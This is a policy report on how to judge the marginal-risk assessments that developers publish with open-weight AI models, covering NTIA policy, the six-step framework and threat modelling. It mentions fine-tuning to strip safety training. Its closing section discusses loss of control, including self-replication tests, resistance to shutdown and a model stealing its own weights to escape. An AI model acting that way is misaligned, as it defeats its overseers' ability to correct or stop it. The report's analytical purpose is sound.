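# Grading the Marginal-Risk Assessments Published with Open-Weight AI Models

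## What a marginal-risk assessment is and why open-weight developers publish one

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers often argue that releasing one adds little risk, because people can already get much the same help from other models, search engines or books. A marginal-risk assessment is the part of the release documents where the developer argues how much risk the release adds. The argument has to be right before the release because nobody can take the parameters back.

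### What the developer gives away

A language model computes an output from an input, such as a question, using a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, the developer runs the model on enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The trained weights are stored as a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

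Many developers keep that file to themselves and let the public use the model over the internet, through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other people's software send requests to the model. Publishing the weights gives the public much more access, but it does not necessarily make a model "open source". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, notes that most developers who publish weights hold back the training code and data. Meta's Llama models also carry restrictive licences.

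The *Background* chapter of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's (NTIA) 2024 report on open weights lists three consequences of publishing a model's weights. Users can change the model, they can run it on whatever machines they like, and the developer can no longer control or see what they do with it.

Changing a model costs far less than training one. A user can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples), store its numbers at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller machine, or merge it with another model. A small firm can use these methods to adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking. Someone can also fine-tune a model on harmful examples, which can undo the developer's safety training so that the model stops refusing dangerous requests, and then share the altered copy.

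A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, close an account, or repair a weakness for every user at once, but it can do none of this for copies on other people's machines. Download sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues count such takedowns as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but they don't remove copies that people have saved or posted elsewhere. The French developer Mistral AI released one model, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Takedown requests may work somewhat better against very large models, whose users tend to need commercial data centres. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, takes the developer's loss of control as given and asks where else export rules could have an effect.

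Running a model locally keeps patient records and bank data away from the developer. It keeps evidence of misuse away from the developer too.

Closed models can be misused too. People use carefully built prompts to get forbidden answers from them, and some providers let customers fine-tune their models, which can also remove safeguards. But when asked about misuse, a closed provider can point to its logs and its ability to cut people off. A developer about to publish weights has much less of either to point to, so its case tends to rest on a comparison with what people could do if the weights stayed private.

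### Risk with the release minus risk without it

Marginal risk is a difference:

*marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without the release*

Absolute risk is the total risk of a given harm, whatever its source. Marginal risk is the absolute risk with a model released minus what the absolute risk would have been if the model had stayed private. The second quantity has to be estimated, because no one can observe what would have happened without the release.

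Marginal risk can be much smaller than absolute risk. Suppose that phishing (fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords) succeeds a million times a year in some country, and that a new open-weight model would raise the figure to 1,001,000. The absolute risk is high, but the marginal risk is 1,000 cases, about 0.1% of the total, because criminals already have tools that write convincing messages.

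Now suppose that the yearly chance of someone releasing an engineered pathogen is 1 in 100,000, and that a new model would raise it to 5 in 100,000 by helping people complete laboratory steps they could not manage before. The absolute risk is still low, at 1 in 20,000 a year, but the model accounts for four-fifths of it. (Marginal risk can never exceed absolute risk, so a "high" marginal risk here means a high share of the absolute risk.) Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the harm would be. If the pathogen would kill a million people, the expected toll rises from 10 deaths a year to 50.

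The researchers who pressed for this test of open models use "marginal risk" to mean risk compared with closed models and other technology. They have had to correct readers who took "marginal" in its everyday sense and thought it meant the risk was low, and they agree that the risk needs assessing in advance. NTIA warns that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another that is equally unsafe. Simply subtracting the existing risk would miss this problem, because it would put the added risk near zero.

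### The answer depends on the comparison

"Without the release" can describe several different situations. Imagine a test in which people with no training attempt a safe stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. Of 100 people who use the new open-weight model with its safeguards removed, 50 succeed. Testers could set that figure against any of these, all invented:

| What the comparison group of 100 uses | Successes | Added by the new model |
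|---|---|---|
| Search engines and books, no AI | 20 | 30 |
| A closed model with its safeguards on | 30 | 20 |
| The best open-weight model already available, safeguards removed | 45 | 5 |

Testers use the term "uplift" for how much a model improves a person's performance on such a task. Here, 30, 20 and 5 people in 100 are all correct figures for the same model's uplift.

Each figure measures something different. The comparison with the non-AI baseline of search engines and books shows whether AI affects this harm at all. A legislator deciding whether to treat open and closed models differently needs the comparison with closed models. The comparison with existing open-weight models shows whether this release changes what a malicious person can download. A developer who reports only that last figure can truthfully write "little marginal risk" about a model that raises a novice's success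 rate from 20 percent without AI to 50 percent, if existing open-weight models already raise it about as much.

NTIA's definition of marginal risk uses all three comparisons. Its report counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for large open-weight models than for comparable closed ones, greater than the risk from non-AI technology and from smaller models, and additional to the risk from open-weight models already released. Applied strictly to the invented test, this definition would give the smallest figure, 5. The definition suits a government asking which harms it could still prevent by restricting future releases, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

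### From a Stanford brief to federal policy

In a December 2023 Stanford University policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues called marginal risk the critical question about open models and the evidence for it "quite limited". They wrote that studies in which language models gave out dangerous biological information did not mention that Wikipedia and the US National Academies published the same information, and that a would-be attacker would still need laboratory skill and equipment. They argued that the hard part of disinformation was spreading it, and that the danger of phishing lay mainly in the malware that came with a message. In software security, they expected defenders to gain as well as attackers.

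Bommasani and colleagues made an exception for sexual imagery. Open image generators had made it substantially easier to produce child abuse material and intimate pictures of real people without their consent, and closed models' safeguards worked better there. These judgements all concerned the models of 2023, and the researchers added that thin evidence did not mean the other risks were absent. Several of them soon helped turn the idea into a six-step framework for assessing a risk.

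President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, to report on open weights, and the agency asked for public comment. Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and GitHub all urged it to judge open models by their marginal risk, and some developers that did so now defend their own releases by that standard. Groups with no models to release, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, made the same request. GitHub added that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions.

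In its report of July 30, 2024, NTIA (2024) considered restricting open weights, promoting them, or monitoring them while building the capacity to respond. It chose monitoring because, according to its *Recommendations*, the evidence on marginal risk was too thin to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future. The agency wanted the government to collect evidence on each risk, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when a risk crossed one. It conceded that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

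Closed models would serve as an early warning, since open models tend to reach the same abilities later. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* cites commenters whose estimates of the delay range from six months to a year and a half. Bengio and colleagues more recently estimated it at under a year.

The agency also called quantifying marginal risk "extremely difficult" and observed that researchers mostly study models that have already been released. Even under this plan, evidence strong enough to justify withholding a model might therefore arrive only after its release. Before release, only the developer and those it gives access can test the model, which is the best reason to want developers to publish an assessment.

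Federal policy has since changed several times. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, in January 2025. His AI Action Plan that July backed open models outright, on the grounds that American ones have "geostrategic value", according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025). On June 2, 2026, he signed an order for a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to certain advanced models before release. Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, a law firm's commentary, describes the order as a marked departure for his administration.

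The scheme at first excluded open-weight models. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the text that officials showed to companies in early August covered only closed models and said that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) thought a voluntary scheme was the wrong tool for Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Nine days after the first Axios story, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) relayed reports that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models. By mid-October the government had still not published the framework, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the models it covers among the things still unclear. Anyone outside government who wants to know how much risk a release adds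 before the weights go out depends largely on what the developer chooses to publish.

### Where to find an assessment, and what a rater looks for

Developers publish marginal-risk assessments in different places. An assessment may be a paragraph in the model card (the document that describes a model's properties, tests and limits), a section of the technical report on how the developer built the model, a separate safety paper, or two sentences in the blog post announcing the release. Often it is spread across several of these, with the conclusion in one and the test results in another.

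Companies that build products on a model have reason to read it, since they inherit the model's flaws. So do the sites that host the files, and officials deciding whether to intervene. Raters, the outside people or bodies who score developers' safety practice from published evidence, read it for five things:

- Specific threats. A useful assessment states who would cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. "Misuse in biology" is too vague to test; "a person without laboratory training trying to grow a known virus" is not.
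- A comparison with open-weight models already available, by name and on the same tests.
- A non-AI baseline, meaning what the same person could achieve with search engines, books, ordinary software or expert help.
- Uncertainty: how large the tests were, how far the results could be off, and how hard the testers tried to bring out everything the model can do. Some developers, among them OpenAI with its gpt-oss models, retrain a copy for harmful use to find out.
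- Withholding conditions, the findings that the developer said beforehand would stop or delay publication. If it named none, a reader cannot tell whether any test result would have kept the weights private.

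## The six-step framework and its first use in grading

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-step framework for judging the marginal risk of open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The framework includes specific threats, a non-AI baseline and an account of uncertainty. "Foundation model" is their term for a large general-purpose model, such as a language model or an image generator, that other people build on. The paper has 25 authors from 16 organisations, including Princeton, Stanford, Meta and Hugging Face. They borrowed the method from computer security, where engineers work out who might attack a system, and how, before deciding what to protect.

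The six-step framework was meant to explain why researchers looking at the same models disagreed so sharply about the danger. For example, they disagreed about the danger of models providing biological information that is also on the internet. Both sides could be right, because each had done only part of the analysis.

### What each step requires

The analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time. Phishing shows what would count as an answer.

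1. Threat identification. The analyst names the harm, the way someone would carry it out, and the attacker's skill and resources. "Phishing" is too broad. "A scammer with no technical skill uses a model to write thousands of emails tailored to their recipients" is an answer.
2. Existing risk. How much of this harm happens without open models? A few stories of successful scams are a start, but a full answer covers how often phishing succeeds and what it costs the victims.
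3. Existing defences. What already stops the attack, and how well? It isn't enough to mention spam filters; the analyst has to say how much they catch.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. The analyst shows that open models let attackers do more harm than before, given the defences in step 3. A test in which a model writes convincing phishing emails does not show this, because filters can catch such emails whether a person or a model wrote them. If the comparison is with a closed model, the analyst has to check how well that model's safeguards hold up in practice.
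5. Ease of defending against new risks. Defenders will adapt, sometimes with the help of the same models. An answer says which new defences are feasible and how much of the added risk they would remove.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The analyst states what the conclusion depends on, such as how fast models improve, how cheap they become to run, and how quickly attackers take them up.

Steps 2 and 3 describe the world without open models, which is the baseline for measuring marginal risk. Steps 4 and 5 estimate the difference open models make, first with today's defences and then with defences that people could build in response.

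### Finding software flaws: a low marginal risk in 2024

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples, which they called preliminary. One was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws in other software.

The attackers here range from lone hackers to groups working for a state (step 1). They already have an advantage because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to guard against all of them. They also have older tools: fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing break-ins (step 2). Defenders run similar tools on their own code, layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, and pay outsiders who report bugs (step 3).

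For step 4, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating this work with open models. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for it, but it was unclear whether those tools ran on open models. The comparison with closed models also showed little difference. Both ChatGPT and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 found a recently reported flaw in code they were given. A programmer checking their own code would send the same request as an attacker, so a closed-model provider that monitors its users might not recognise the misuse.

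Defenders could use the new models too (step 5). Researchers had used language models to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer, and Google was using them to explain what suspicious files do. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers (step 6).

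In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but later models have made that conclusion out of date. Readers can check whether each assumption in step 6 still holds. A developer who cites the 2024 conclusion for a new model without checking those assumptions has not assessed that model.

The conclusion also did not cover writing malware, which Kapoor and colleagues said needed its own analysis. They complained that researchers often lump different cyber threats together. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) breaks attacks on computer systems into seven steps and assesses the marginal risk at each. However, it compares AI with traditional attack methods, so its results concern what AI adds to hacking rather than what publishing weights adds.

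### Intimate images: a demonstrated harm

The other example was sexual imagery of real people, digitally altered without their consent. Here too, people had long used older tools such as Photoshop. By 2020, a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used simpler technology to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

The difference was in steps 4 and 5. Users can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person, and once someone shares the altered model, people with no technical skill can use it. Closed models' safeguards work better against this misuse, as the 2023 Stanford brief had noted. Kapoor and colleagues could also cite real incidents with victims.

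Defence also looked hard. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop them spreading. Platforms can take down images, and hosting sites can remove models tailored for this purpose, but users can move to anonymous or encrypted channels. Better safeguards in future models would not help much, because people would keep misusing the ones already released. Kapoor and colleagues found the marginal risk "considerable".

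Older tools existed in both cases, so their existence could not have decided either one. Writing "people can already do this with existing software" in a release document only begins step 2 and leaves four more steps to complete.

### Seven earlier studies, scored

Kapoor and colleagues then chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and scored each study on every step. This was the first time anyone had used the framework for grading.

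| Misuse studied | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing (personalised scam emails) | complete | partial | absent | absent | partial | absent |
| Cyberattacks | partial | absent | partial | absent | partial | absent |
| Disinformation | complete | partial | absent | absent | partial | complete |
| Biological weapons | complete | absent | partial | absent | absent | absent |
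| Voice-cloning scams | complete | partial | partial | partial | partial | complete |
| Intimate images without consent | complete | partial | absent | partial | partial | absent |
| Child sexual abuse material | complete | complete | complete | complete | complete | complete |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Nearly all of them described the threat well, but four offered no evidence of marginal risk.

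The 2023 biological study by Gopal and colleagues did worst. It described a clear threat, an untrained person obtaining a pandemic pathogen, but did not compare the model's help with what people can find on the internet or get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. Musser's disinformation study, also from 2023, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write but left out the cost of spreading it, which Kapoor and colleagues thought was likely to be larger.

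Thiel and colleagues (2023), who studied child sexual abuse material, were the only ones to complete every step. They measured the starting point and found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined. They traced most of the computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and described how users had disabled its watermarking. They also described the burden on police and moderators, who have to search through ever more realistic fakes to find children in real danger, and discussed where each possible defence would fall short.

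The scores involve considerable judgement. Kapoor and colleagues explain each score but give no general rule for separating "absent" from "partial". The phishing study got "absent" for existing defences despite briefly discussing some, while the cyber study got "partial" for giving examples without deep analysis. The table also includes only one study per harm, so it cannot represent everything known about each harm in early 2024.

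Kapoor and colleagues caution that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, only insufficient on its own to show that open models add risk. Some of the studies never set out to compare open models with anything else. Gopal and colleagues could be entirely right about what a model told people, and the marginal risk could still be zero or very large. The table therefore supports the conclusion that nobody has yet shown that open models add risk, though a developer might wrongly cite it as evidence that the risk is low.

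### Applying the steps to a release document

A rater can use the six steps as headings but has to adapt them. Kapoor and colleagues designed them for research on a kind of misuse across all open models, whereas a release document concerns one model. Read literally, steps 2 and 3 describe a world without any open foundation models, but such models already exist. The rater therefore has to replace "without open models" with "without this model". Kapoor and colleagues did allow for other baselines, and they expected the framework to help people assess later releases.

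The workload also changes, because a document that covers five threats needs thirty answers, six for each threat. Some of those answers concern things the developer neither controls nor measures, such as how well banks catch scams. The framework also has no step for elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full capability. This omission matters a lot when a developer tests its own product, though it matters little in a survey of the literature.

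The six-step framework also covers only deliberate misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, includes accidents too. A user who fine-tunes a model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its safety training, and a flaw in one popular model can spread to everything built on it.

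A larger problem is that the six steps contain no rule for deciding whether to release a model, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. Their framework offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk or to account for the drawbacks of keeping a model closed, and it cannot deal with risks that nobody has thought of. The study by Thiel and colleagues got full marks and reported serious harm, so a high score reflects a thorough analysis, not a safe model. A developer could complete all six steps, find considerable risk and release the model anyway without breaking any rule in the framework. A rater therefore has to check separately whether the developer has stated conditions for withholding the model. Such conditions may be hard to find, since Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They argue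 that these thresholds should be more cautious than those for closed models, because a developer has few safeguards left once the weights are out.

### Who has to prove what

Any gap Kapoor and colleagues found in a study counted against the claim that open models add risk, whereas the same gap in a release document counts against the developer's claim that they don't. Whether that reversal is fair depends on who should carry the burden of proof.

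In a March 2024 letter to NTIA, published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), many of the same researchers put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that open models pose unique risks. They wrote that these people "must show how open models differ" from search engines, Wikipedia, closed models and other sources of the same threat. Except on sexual imagery, they wanted any substantive requirements on developers to rest on "substantial empirical evidence".

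AI Frontiers' guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that caution can itself do harm. If the most capable models stay closed, everyone depends on a few firms whose products they cannot inspect or adapt. Strict rules also fall unevenly, since a closed developer can comply by controlling access and an open one cannot. Banks, social media platforms and suppliers of dangerous materials can all block harm at later stages. The commentary would therefore permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only where a risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome remedy exists. A strict demand for proof of safety would also stop every release, because nobody can prove a model harmless against every possible misuse. But the commentary's case rests partly on its judgement in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible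 advantages, which needs checking again with each generation of models.

The argument for putting the burden of proof on developers draws on other dangerous industries. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) note in *Affirmative safety* that the designer of a nuclear reactor has to show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. They suggest that AI developers should also have to show regulators that risks stay below set limits. Their illustrative limit for AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. The principle is easier to apply to AI than the calculation, because engineers can study how pumps and valves fail, but no comparable record exists for estimating the chance that a language model leads to a biological attack.

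The argument is stronger for open weights because their release can't be undone. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) want developers to release weights only with credible evidence that the risks can be mitigated. They warn against treating the lack of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety, because a model may cross a dangerous threshold before anyone notices.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object that developers hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. Developers also have a reason not to write dangers down, since a plaintiff's lawyer might later find the document. The wait for more research on marginal risk could therefore last indefinitely, and Casper and colleagues complain that those who call for such research have not said what would count as finishing it.

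The two sides agree more about release documents than about restrictions. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their models, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for instance by requiring a risk assessment. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but regard it as a reason to adopt process rules. The AI Frontiers commentary, which opposes restrictions, says that governments could if necessary require outside testing before release and a documented decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers should evaluate the risks before releasing open weights, including with extra tests that account for users who remove the safeguards. The remaining dispute is mostly about what should happen when an honest assessment gives an unclear result.

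A rater doesn't have to settle what the law should permit. A developer who writes that a model adds little risk has made a factual claim, and a rater can reasonably expect the developer to support it. The caveat from Kapoor and colleagues then applies in reverse, so an incomplete release document shows only that the developer has not shown the added risk to be small, not that the model is dangerous.

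## Specifying the threats

A developer can name its threats in four words: "CBRN and cyber risks", where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No test result could contradict those words, because they mention no attacker, no method and no obstacle. A specific threat model answers five questions:

- Who would cause the harm?
- What skill, money, equipment and time do they have?
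- What steps lead from their intention to the harm?
- Which of those steps stops most such people now?
- How would this model help them past it?

Kapoor and colleagues ask for the first three answers in the threat-identification step of their framework. The other two answers connect the threat to marginal risk, because help with a step that attackers can already complete adds very little danger.

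Suppose an attack has three steps, and a given type of attacker succeeds at them 90%, 10% and 90% of the time. The chance of completing all three is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 8%. A model that makes the first step certain to succeed raises that chance to only 9%, while one that raises the middle step from 10% to 50% raises it to just over 40%. A developer that tests only the first step could therefore accurately report that its model makes little difference there, yet miss a large increase in the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

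### One cyber threat, filled in

The table below describes a ransom attack in general terms. The attacker comes from Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University. The target and the steps are illustrative.

| Part of the threat model | Ransom attack on a mid-sized company |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Five people who want money, with an informal leader |
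| Skill and resources | They can build software around an AI model. They have commercially available attack tools, rented computers, $50,000 to $1 million, and up to a week. They know little about any particular target. |
| Steps | Choose a company, learn how its systems work, get in, take control of important data, demand payment |
| Step that stops most such groups | Learning enough about unfamiliar systems to use the tools they already have |
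| How the model would help | It answers questions that would otherwise need a specialist |

A reader can dispute any row. Such groups might hire a specialist, for example, or they might fail later, when the company restores its data from backups. Testers can also use the table to design an experiment in which people of similar skill spend a week on a practice network they have never seen, some with the model and some without. If both groups get equally far, the last row is wrong.

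A threat model in this form can also support a numerical estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses four quantities: the number of attackers, the attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. If 100 groups each attack 20 companies a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success, the yearly damage is $20 million. If a model lets each group attack 30 companies and succeed 3% of the time, the damage rises to $45 million. AI could also let the groups attack larger and better-defended victims, which would raise the damage per success.

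Real estimates are much less certain than this. In the general method set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts judge how a model's test scores would change each quantity, and a simulation combines their judgements into a range. The baseline is an attacker who uses little or no AI, so the extra $25 million in the example would be the effect of AI on this crime, not the effect of releasing one model.

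Developers seldom publish anything this detailed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies for managing severe risks. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. One of Meta's scenarios was a fully automated break-in at a company with up-to-date defences, for much less than the black-market price of the same service. It includes a target, a chain of steps and a price for comparison, but leaves out who the attacker is.

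### A common vocabulary for attackers

Zhang looked for descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies, as they stood in April 2026. The start-up Magic gave the most specific description, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others mentioned "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining either term, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Zhang adds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published no such descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

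Zhang's taxonomy, posted in August 2026, describes an attacker by six attributes, each with four or five levels.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types requests into existing chatbots | Makes breakthroughs in what AI can do |
| Prior knowledge of the field | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a tiny cluster | An institution of 100 or more |
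| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months |

The attributes recur in earlier work on stolen model weights, AI in biology, weapons of mass destruction and the stages of a cyberattack. Zhang based the levels on theories of expertise and records of real attackers. The money levels rest mainly on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost under $50,000. Zhang added a few expensive operations at the top. The time levels combine how long American terrorists spent planning with how long hackers stayed inside a network before someone noticed. Zhang acknowledges those are different phases of an attack, so these levels are only approximate.

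A developer would fill in all six attributes before testing and then design the tests to match. Besides the criminal group, Zhang profiles a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone for months in a university laboratory, with little money. This person already has the knowledge, so a quiz that compares novices with and without the model wouldn't show whether it helps this attacker. A better test would give trained biologists the model and see whether it helps them plan. The model card would explain how each test reflected the attacker's profile, and an outside auditor would check it. Zhang also proposes a public register that records the profiles before anyone knows the results, as economists do with their trials. Otherwise a developer could test first and then choose an attacker whom the model happens not to help.

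The levels are harder to apply than they look. Zhang says the microbiologist has hardly used AI beyond consumer chatbots, yet assigns the second level of technical sophistication, which means running one's own model. The criminal group rents its infrastructure but gets the level for attackers who own theirs. Zhang checked the taxonomy against a published list of criteria for a good classification, rather than by asking several people to classify the same attacker and seeing whether they agree. The taxonomy also covers only CBRN and cyber threats, and it describes attackers but not their attacks, so a developer could fill in all six attributes without identifying which step of an attack the model makes easier.

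### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026 takes in the attacker's surroundings as well. Tse and colleagues wrote it for open-weight models near the frontier of capability, as a companion to a more general framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Z.AI, which helped write it, publishes open-weight models itself. The framework sets risk thresholds by considering four dimensions:

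- *Deployment environment* is where people run the model and under what rules. The same weights may end up in a hospital, a bank or a private computer that nobody supervises.
- *Threat source* is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, including malicious users, careless operators and faults in the model.
- *Enabling capability* is what the model can do that makes the harm possible. For open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the model by training it further.
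- *Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover. It improves, for example, when companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are asking for.

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what the society can absorb, so whether a model is acceptable could depend on how well prepared the society is. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge the four dimensions together instead of setting a separate test for each, which leaves a lot to the developer's discretion. Since anyone in the world can download the weights, a developer would also have to say which society's resilience it is judging.

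The framework sorts users into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of an AI developer. Tse and colleagues stress that the groups help one another. For example, an ordinary user can download a copy of a model after a professional team has removed its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

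With open weights, an attacker who can only type requests can still use a copy of the model from which someone more skilled has removed the safeguards. This is a problem for Zhang's suggestion to match the effort of a test to the attacker's own technical skill. For this attacker, Zhang would test whether carefully worded prompts get past the safeguards. The tests should instead assume that even an unskilled attacker has a copy without safeguards.

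Tse and colleagues measure marginal risk against existing tools and closed models, and use it mainly to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. A model that exceeds the best closed models gets the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them gets standard tests, and one well below them gets lighter checks. This ranking does not replace a comparison with other open-weight models, because a model well below the best closed models can still be the most capable one that anybody can download.

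The comparison also goes out of date. Under the framework, developers should re-test the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, later training, architecture, ability to use tools or act as an agent, or mode of release. In the ransom example, a version that can explore a network by itself might remove the obstacle that stopped the group before, and the developer would have to revise the threat model as well as repeat the test. These triggers apply to the developer's own changes and can't cover what other people later do to the weights.

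Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as too dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed model, because its release reaches all four groups of users at once. They concede that closed providers' controls fail too, and that an open community might find threats sooner and so justify raising the threshold for open-weight models over time.

The argument is sound, but the framework does not quantify the difference. The lower threshold applies to the model as released, partly because others can make it more dangerous. A developer that has already retrained the model for harm and measured the result has accounted for part of that difference, so applying the lower threshold to the retrained model would count that part twice. A release document should therefore specify which version its threshold applies to.

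The outcome is one of three zones. Green means full release, yellow means restricted or gradual release, and red means the developer suspends the release. Z.AI chose gradual release for GLM-5.3 in August 2026, letting selected security partners test the model before it published the weights.

### Does loss of control belong in the assessment?

Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways that people can no longer correct or stop. At the extreme, AI systems take over from humans altogether. Kapoor and colleagues set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios" in a footnote. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse than closed release would. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. However, their framework is not quite consistent, because it adopts the general framework's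 red lines, which include loss of control. A developer following it could have to suspend a release over a risk that is not on the list it was given to assess.

Greenblatt's forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) goes further and argues that open weights may reduce the risk of a takeover. Outside researchers can retrain an open-weight model however they like, study it with its refusals removed and examine its internals, which helps them make later systems safer. Open models also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

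Greenblatt estimates that openly releasing models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic. The estimate is very uncertain. Greenblatt puts the added chance of a pandemic like Covid-19 at somewhat more than 0.1% a year and Covid-19's toll at about 30 million. A 0.1% chance gives 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the rest has to come from a higher chance or a deadlier disease.

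Greenblatt accepts these deaths because of a belief that the chance of an AI takeover is roughly 30%. In a world of 8 billion people, a 1-in-80,000 chance that everyone dies amounts to 100,000 expected deaths. If a year of open releases reduced the chance of such a catastrophe by more than that, it would save more lives than it took. But nobody has measured whether outside research has an effect of that size, and Greenblatt says the post doesn't fully justify the claim. The benefit would shrink if AI companies gave outside researchers better access to their closed models. Greenblatt therefore doesn't campaign for such releases, and only advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against them.

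The argument will also stop holding as models become more capable. Greenblatt expects open weights to become harmful on balance once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models' self-replication scores rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Laboratory tests are easier than surviving in the real world, and the institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. Still, assessors can't apply a judgement about mid-2025 models to a new release without checking what the new model can do.

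Developers have good reason to test for loss of control even if Greenblatt is right about the overall balance. A closed model that tried to escape its developer would first have to steal or recreate its own weights. An open-weight model would not face that obstacle, although a large one would still need a lot of hardware. A person could also release a self-copying system on purpose, which is misuse. A developer that classes all self-copying as "loss of control" and excludes that category from its assessment would miss this threat.

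Tests for loss of control are feasible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) breaks the danger into more specific properties, including self-copying, resistance to shutdown and pursuit of power. For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), researchers tested whether AI agents would copy themselves when given the job of keeping a service running while an automatic process kept shutting parts of it down. Without tests like these, a finding of "no substantial evidence" may only mean that few people have looked for it.

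### Threats left out with a reason, and in silence

No developer can test for everything, so a rater also has to judge what was left out. Under Stelling and colleagues' criterion for omissions, a company that leaves out a major risk scores well only if it supports its decision with published research, its own threat modelling or the judgement of named outside experts. It earns more credit if it says what would make it start monitoring the risk. Of the twelve companies, OpenAI scored highest, at 50%, and five scored zero.

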